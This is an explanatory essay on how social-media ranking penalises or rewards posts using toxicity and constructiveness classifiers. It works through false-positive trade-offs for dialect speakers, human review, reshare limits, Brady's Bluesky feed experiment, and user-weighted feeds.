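Suppose two friends trade insults, and three classifiers return 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. At λ = 0.5 the post loses 1.05 points, which would put it at the bottom of the invented platform's ranking. If the platform caps the total penalty at 0.3, the post falls by at most 3,000 of the 10,000 places. The cap limits the damage from each false positive but doesn't reduce their number. A real threat with the same classifier outputs also loses only 0.3, so if it starts at 0.95 it still ranks above many harmless posts. Caps therefore suit mild harms better than severe ones, and the platform can keep a separate rule for severe harms.

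Another option is to reduce the penalty when the classifier is unsure. The platform could train several versions of the classifier on different raters and use the spread of their outputs, u, as a measure of uncertainty:

S = E − λ × max(0, p − ku)

With λ = 0.5 and k = 1, an obvious insult with p = 0.8 and u = 0.05 loses 0.375 points instead of 0.40. A post in unfamiliar slang with p = 0.6 and u = 0.3 loses 0.15 instead of 0.30. This reduces the penalty on harmless slang, but also on abuse written in the same slang.

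The discount fails when every version makes the same mistake, which is when it is most needed. If all the raters are outsiders who misread a dialect, the versions give similar scores, u is small, and the wrong penalty stays. A calibrated p also already accounts for uncertainty, so subtracting ku from it makes sense only if the platform distrusts the calibration or considers a wrongful penalty worse than a miss.

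### Thresholds for each group

If a classifier wrongly flags one group more often, the platform can give that group a higher threshold. How well this works depends on the cause. If the classifier adds a constant to every score for posts in a dialect, raising the threshold by that constant removes the gap with no trade-off. But if it can't distinguish jokes from abuse in the dialect, a higher threshold only replaces false positives with missed abuse, as in the earlier example.

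The conflict between calibration and equal error rates also remains, even if the classifier understands both groups equally well. Let π be the share of a group's posts that are hostile, R the recall and P the precision. The flagged hostile posts make up Rπ of all the group's posts, and for each of them there are (1 − P)/P harmless flagged ones. The false positive rate is therefore

f = R × π/(1 − π) × (1 − P)/P

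Suppose a classifier has 80% recall and 60% precision for each of two groups, but 5% of one group's posts are hostile and 10% of the other's. The false positive rates are then 2.8% and 5.9%. To make them equal, the platform has to let recall or precision differ between the groups. If precision differs, a flag is more likely to be right for one group than for the other.

To apply a different penalty threshold to each group of writers, a platform has to know which group a writer belongs to. Asking writers means collecting sensitive data. If the platform guesses from the text instead, a hostile writer can imitate a group's dialect to get a higher threshold.

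### Human review and appeals

Human reviewers can check flagged posts before the platform strongly demotes them. How much this helps depends on whether reviewers make the same mistakes as the classifier. The invented platform flags 400 hostile posts and 570 harmless ones, and the dialect group wrote 143 of the harmless posts. In the table, reviewers are assumed to be right 90% of the time, except in the rows where they misread the group's slang and call 100 of those 143 posts hostile.

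| Review before demotion | Harmless posts demoted | Of these, by the dialect group | Hostile posts demoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 570 | 143 (25%) | 400 |
| One reviewer | 57 | 14 (25%) | 360 |
| One reviewer who misreads the slang | 143 | 100 (70%) | 360 |
| Two who must agree, with independent errors | 6 | 1 (25%) | 324 |
| Two who must agree, and misread the same slang | 104 | 100 (96%) | 324 |

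Review reduces wrongful demotions in every row but increases misses. If the reviewers misread the same posts as the classifier, nearly all the remaining mistakes fall on one group, and adding a second reviewer with the same background barely reduces them. This is a realistic concern, because the moderators in Mehta and Giunchiglia's study recognised only 38% of the possible harms in young people's expressions. The platform would do better to send posts to reviewers who know the dialect than to add more reviewers who don't.

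Review also takes time, and a post can reach most of its audience before the review ends. Leaving posts alone until then lets threats spread, but demoting them takes readers away from harmless authors. A sensible compromise is to apply a small, capped penalty at once and a strong one only after the review.

Appeals correct only false positives, and only when authors know about the demotion. They also come late. If a post gets 80% of its views on the first day and an appeal takes two days, winning it restores at most a fifth of the lost audience. The platform could add the lost exposure to the author's next few posts. False negatives need a separate route, such as user reports.

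### Limiting reshares instead of judging posts

Facebook has tried to slow the spread of harmful posts without classifying them. A team working on societal violence wanted tools for crises. Its internal plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, proposed testing three changes in most of the countries the company considered most at risk of violence, excluding the United States.

The first change was a speed limit on posts that were being reshared in quick succession. The second demoted reshares at a depth of two or more. When Ana shares a page's post, the depth is one, and when her friend reshares it from Ana, the depth is two. The third removed a ranking model that rewarded posts likely to produce further shares. Facebook had already removed the model for political and health posts, but its political classifier missed too many political posts in many at-risk countries, so the team wanted to remove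 the model for all posts.

According to the plan, changes that ignore content were preferable because they could fill gaps in fact-checking and classifier coverage, and were easier to defend than "judgement calls on individual pieces of content". The team also reported that, of its tools, such changes had the highest recall for content that might lead to violence in crises such as those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. A colleague asked whether the evidence linking reshare depth to inflammatory posts came only from the United States. A reply cited analyses from India and Indonesia, and said that demotions based on reshare depth had reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

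The experiment was to run for a month, with 3% of users divided among the three changes and 1% in a control group. The document is a plan, so it can't say which change worked best. [It also leaves a measurement problem, because the team meant to count inflammatory content in the very countries where its classifiers had gaps.]

A reshare limit doesn't classify language, so slang can't cause errors, but it also demotes harmless posts. Suppose 1,000 posts reach a reshare depth of two and 60 are inflammatory. Demoting all 1,000 gives 100% recall for that group and 6% precision. The other 940 may include evacuation notices and appeals for blood donors, and the team planned to measure the effect on "essential content". People with few followers are probably affected most, since they rely on others to share their posts. These harms are easier to justify for a short emergency measure than for a permanent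 one.

### A feed that reduces the influence of extreme users

William Brady and colleagues tested another approach in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). They randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users, all Democrats or Republicans, to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, the second showed the newest posts first, and the third, called "diversified extremity", was meant to limit the influence of a small number of extreme users.

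Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the third feed showed less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed. After the election, users of the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more. They also judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts. The feed did not significantly change how much they thought the two parties disliked each other.

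In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says that the team was not making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself". The study's supplement describes something different. For political and social posts, it adjusts the ranking with

αP(toxic) + βP(constructive) + γ(superposter)

The feed penalised toxic posts and posts by superposters, and promoted constructive ones. Perspective supplied the probabilities that a post was toxic or constructive. The superposter penalty, the only rule that did not depend on a post's text, applied to anyone who posted more than five times in 24 hours and reset each day. GPT-4o-mini decided which posts were political or social, and the feed ranked all others by predicted engagement alone. The team had already blocked profiles that repeatedly triggered its filters for hate speech, spam and sexual content, so repeated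 filter errors could exclude an author entirely.

In one of the supplement's own examples, Perspective wrongly labelled a post as toxic. The post was full of swearing, but it expressed delight that someone had improved the interface of Blender, a graphics program. The formula would not penalise this post because it isn't political, but someone who celebrated an election result in the same words would lose readers.

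An early version of the formula was tougher on ordinary chat than it looks. In a pilot, Brady and colleagues multiplied the logarithm of a post's likes by

M = (0.965 × P(toxic) + 1.02 × P(constructive)) / (P(toxic) + P(constructive))

One insult in the supplement scored 0.823 for toxicity and 0.146 for constructiveness, which gives an M of 0.973. With 1,000 likes, it would rank level with an unadjusted post that had about 830. A harmless joke that scored 0.04 and 0.01 would have an M of 0.976. With 1,000 likes, it would rank as if it had about 850, so it would lose almost as much as the insult. This happens because dividing by the sum of the two scores makes M depend only on their ratio, however small both are. The linear sum in the main experiment avoids this problem.

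Brady's study also used Perspective to measure the toxicity of the resulting feeds. In the published review file, one referee objected that an algorithm designed to reduce toxicity would do so almost mechanically. The referee also noticed that, in the draft results, the new feed showed less constructive content than the engagement feed, although the formula promoted constructive content. The finding on enjoyment is more informative because it comes from the users' own answers.

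The chronological feed, which didn't use a classifier to rank posts, came closest to the actual mix of posts on Bluesky. No group had the superposter rule alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the new feed's effect came from that rule. A platform that wanted to avoid judging text would need to test the rule by itself. The rule also has false positives, such as a volunteer who posts six road closures during a flood.

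### Rewarding constructive posts

Some designers prefer to promote good posts instead of demoting bad ones, as the bridging arms of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did. If q is a classifier's estimate that a post is constructive, the score becomes

S = E + βq

A feed has a limited number of places near the top, so withholding a bonus has the same effect as a penalty, though it sounds gentler. Suppose the bonus is the classifier's score multiplied by β, with β set to 0.2, and two neighbours post equally useful advice about a broken heating system. The classifier scores the post written in newspaper style 0.7 and the one written in slang 0.1. The slang post falls 0.12 points behind, or about 1,200 places on the invented platform.

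When a platform rewards constructive posts instead of penalising harmful ones, innocent authors lose out through false negatives rather than false positives. Suppose the invented platform has 500 constructive posts, 50 of them by the dialect group, and the classifier's recall is 80% for other writers but 40% for the group. Then 360 of the other writers' 450 posts get the bonus, compared with 20 of the group's 50. Nobody has flagged the group's other 30 posts, so their authors have nothing to appeal against, and an audit that counts only wrongful flags would miss the loss.

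Perspective defines constructive comments as those that make "specific or well-reasoned points" without disrespect or provocation. In Brady's supplement, the examples that meet this definition discuss energy use, school air conditioning and the history of women in the building trades, while those that don't include "There's your fucking winning strategy." A definition like this favours people who write short essays. It does not reward jokes, greetings and news between friends, which are harmless without being constructive and probably make up much of what young people post.

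False positives also matter, because they give the wrong posts extra readers. Someone can argue in specific, measured sentences, without obvious disrespect, for excluding an ethnic group. Brady's team planned for cruder posts that wish death on a group and then claim to respect other opinions, by checking for toxicity first. This brings back the toxicity classifier's errors. Writers can also learn the rewarded style, or have a language model rewrite a hostile post in it.

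A platform can instead reward posts that people on both sides of a political divide approve of. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* describes an arm of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge that inserted posts predicted to interest both Republicans and Democrats. A model of readers' reactions is less likely to penalise posts for using slang, but it has little data on posts that only one small community sees.

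### Letting users set the goal

Alexandria, the system by Kolluri and colleagues, lets each user choose which values should raise or lower posts in their feed. The ranking adds up the language model's scores for those values:

S = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Here v is the score for a value and w is the weight the user gives it. A negative weight makes the value a penalty. Users who want different things can set different weights, so the platform doesn't have to choose one set for everyone. Kumar and colleagues' results with individual thresholds suggest that this kind of personalisation is very useful.

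Letting users adjust the weights doesn't correct a classifier's errors. If Alexandria scores a post wrongly, changing a weight only makes the error count for more or less. Readers also control the weights, although the errors harm authors. If a classifier mislabels a teenager's slang and 70% of readers keep a default penalty, the teenager can regain reach among at most the other 30%. The default weights therefore need the same audit as a penalty that nobody can change.

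Language models also let users state their goal in words. A user might write, "Keep my friends' teasing, but hide insults from strangers," and a model would reorder the next 50 posts accordingly. No single λp can express that request. The model would need to know who the user's friends are and to recognise teasing, which is hard for current classifiers.

A short instruction such as "fewer arguments" doesn't specify which posts a model should lower. It could lower a tenant's complaint about a landlord along with a quarrel between strangers. Two models may also treat the same words differently, as happened with slurs in positive sentences in the Annenberg test. The fixed questions and published formula in Piccardi's experiment reduced this problem because outsiders could use them to trace why a post fell in the ranking.

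A model that returns only a final ranking leaves no such record. An auditor can still submit the same 50 posts several times in shuffled order, then replace one phrase in a post with its dialect equivalent and submit them again. If shuffling alone moves the post about as much as changing the phrase does, the auditor would need many more runs to attribute the difference to the dialect.
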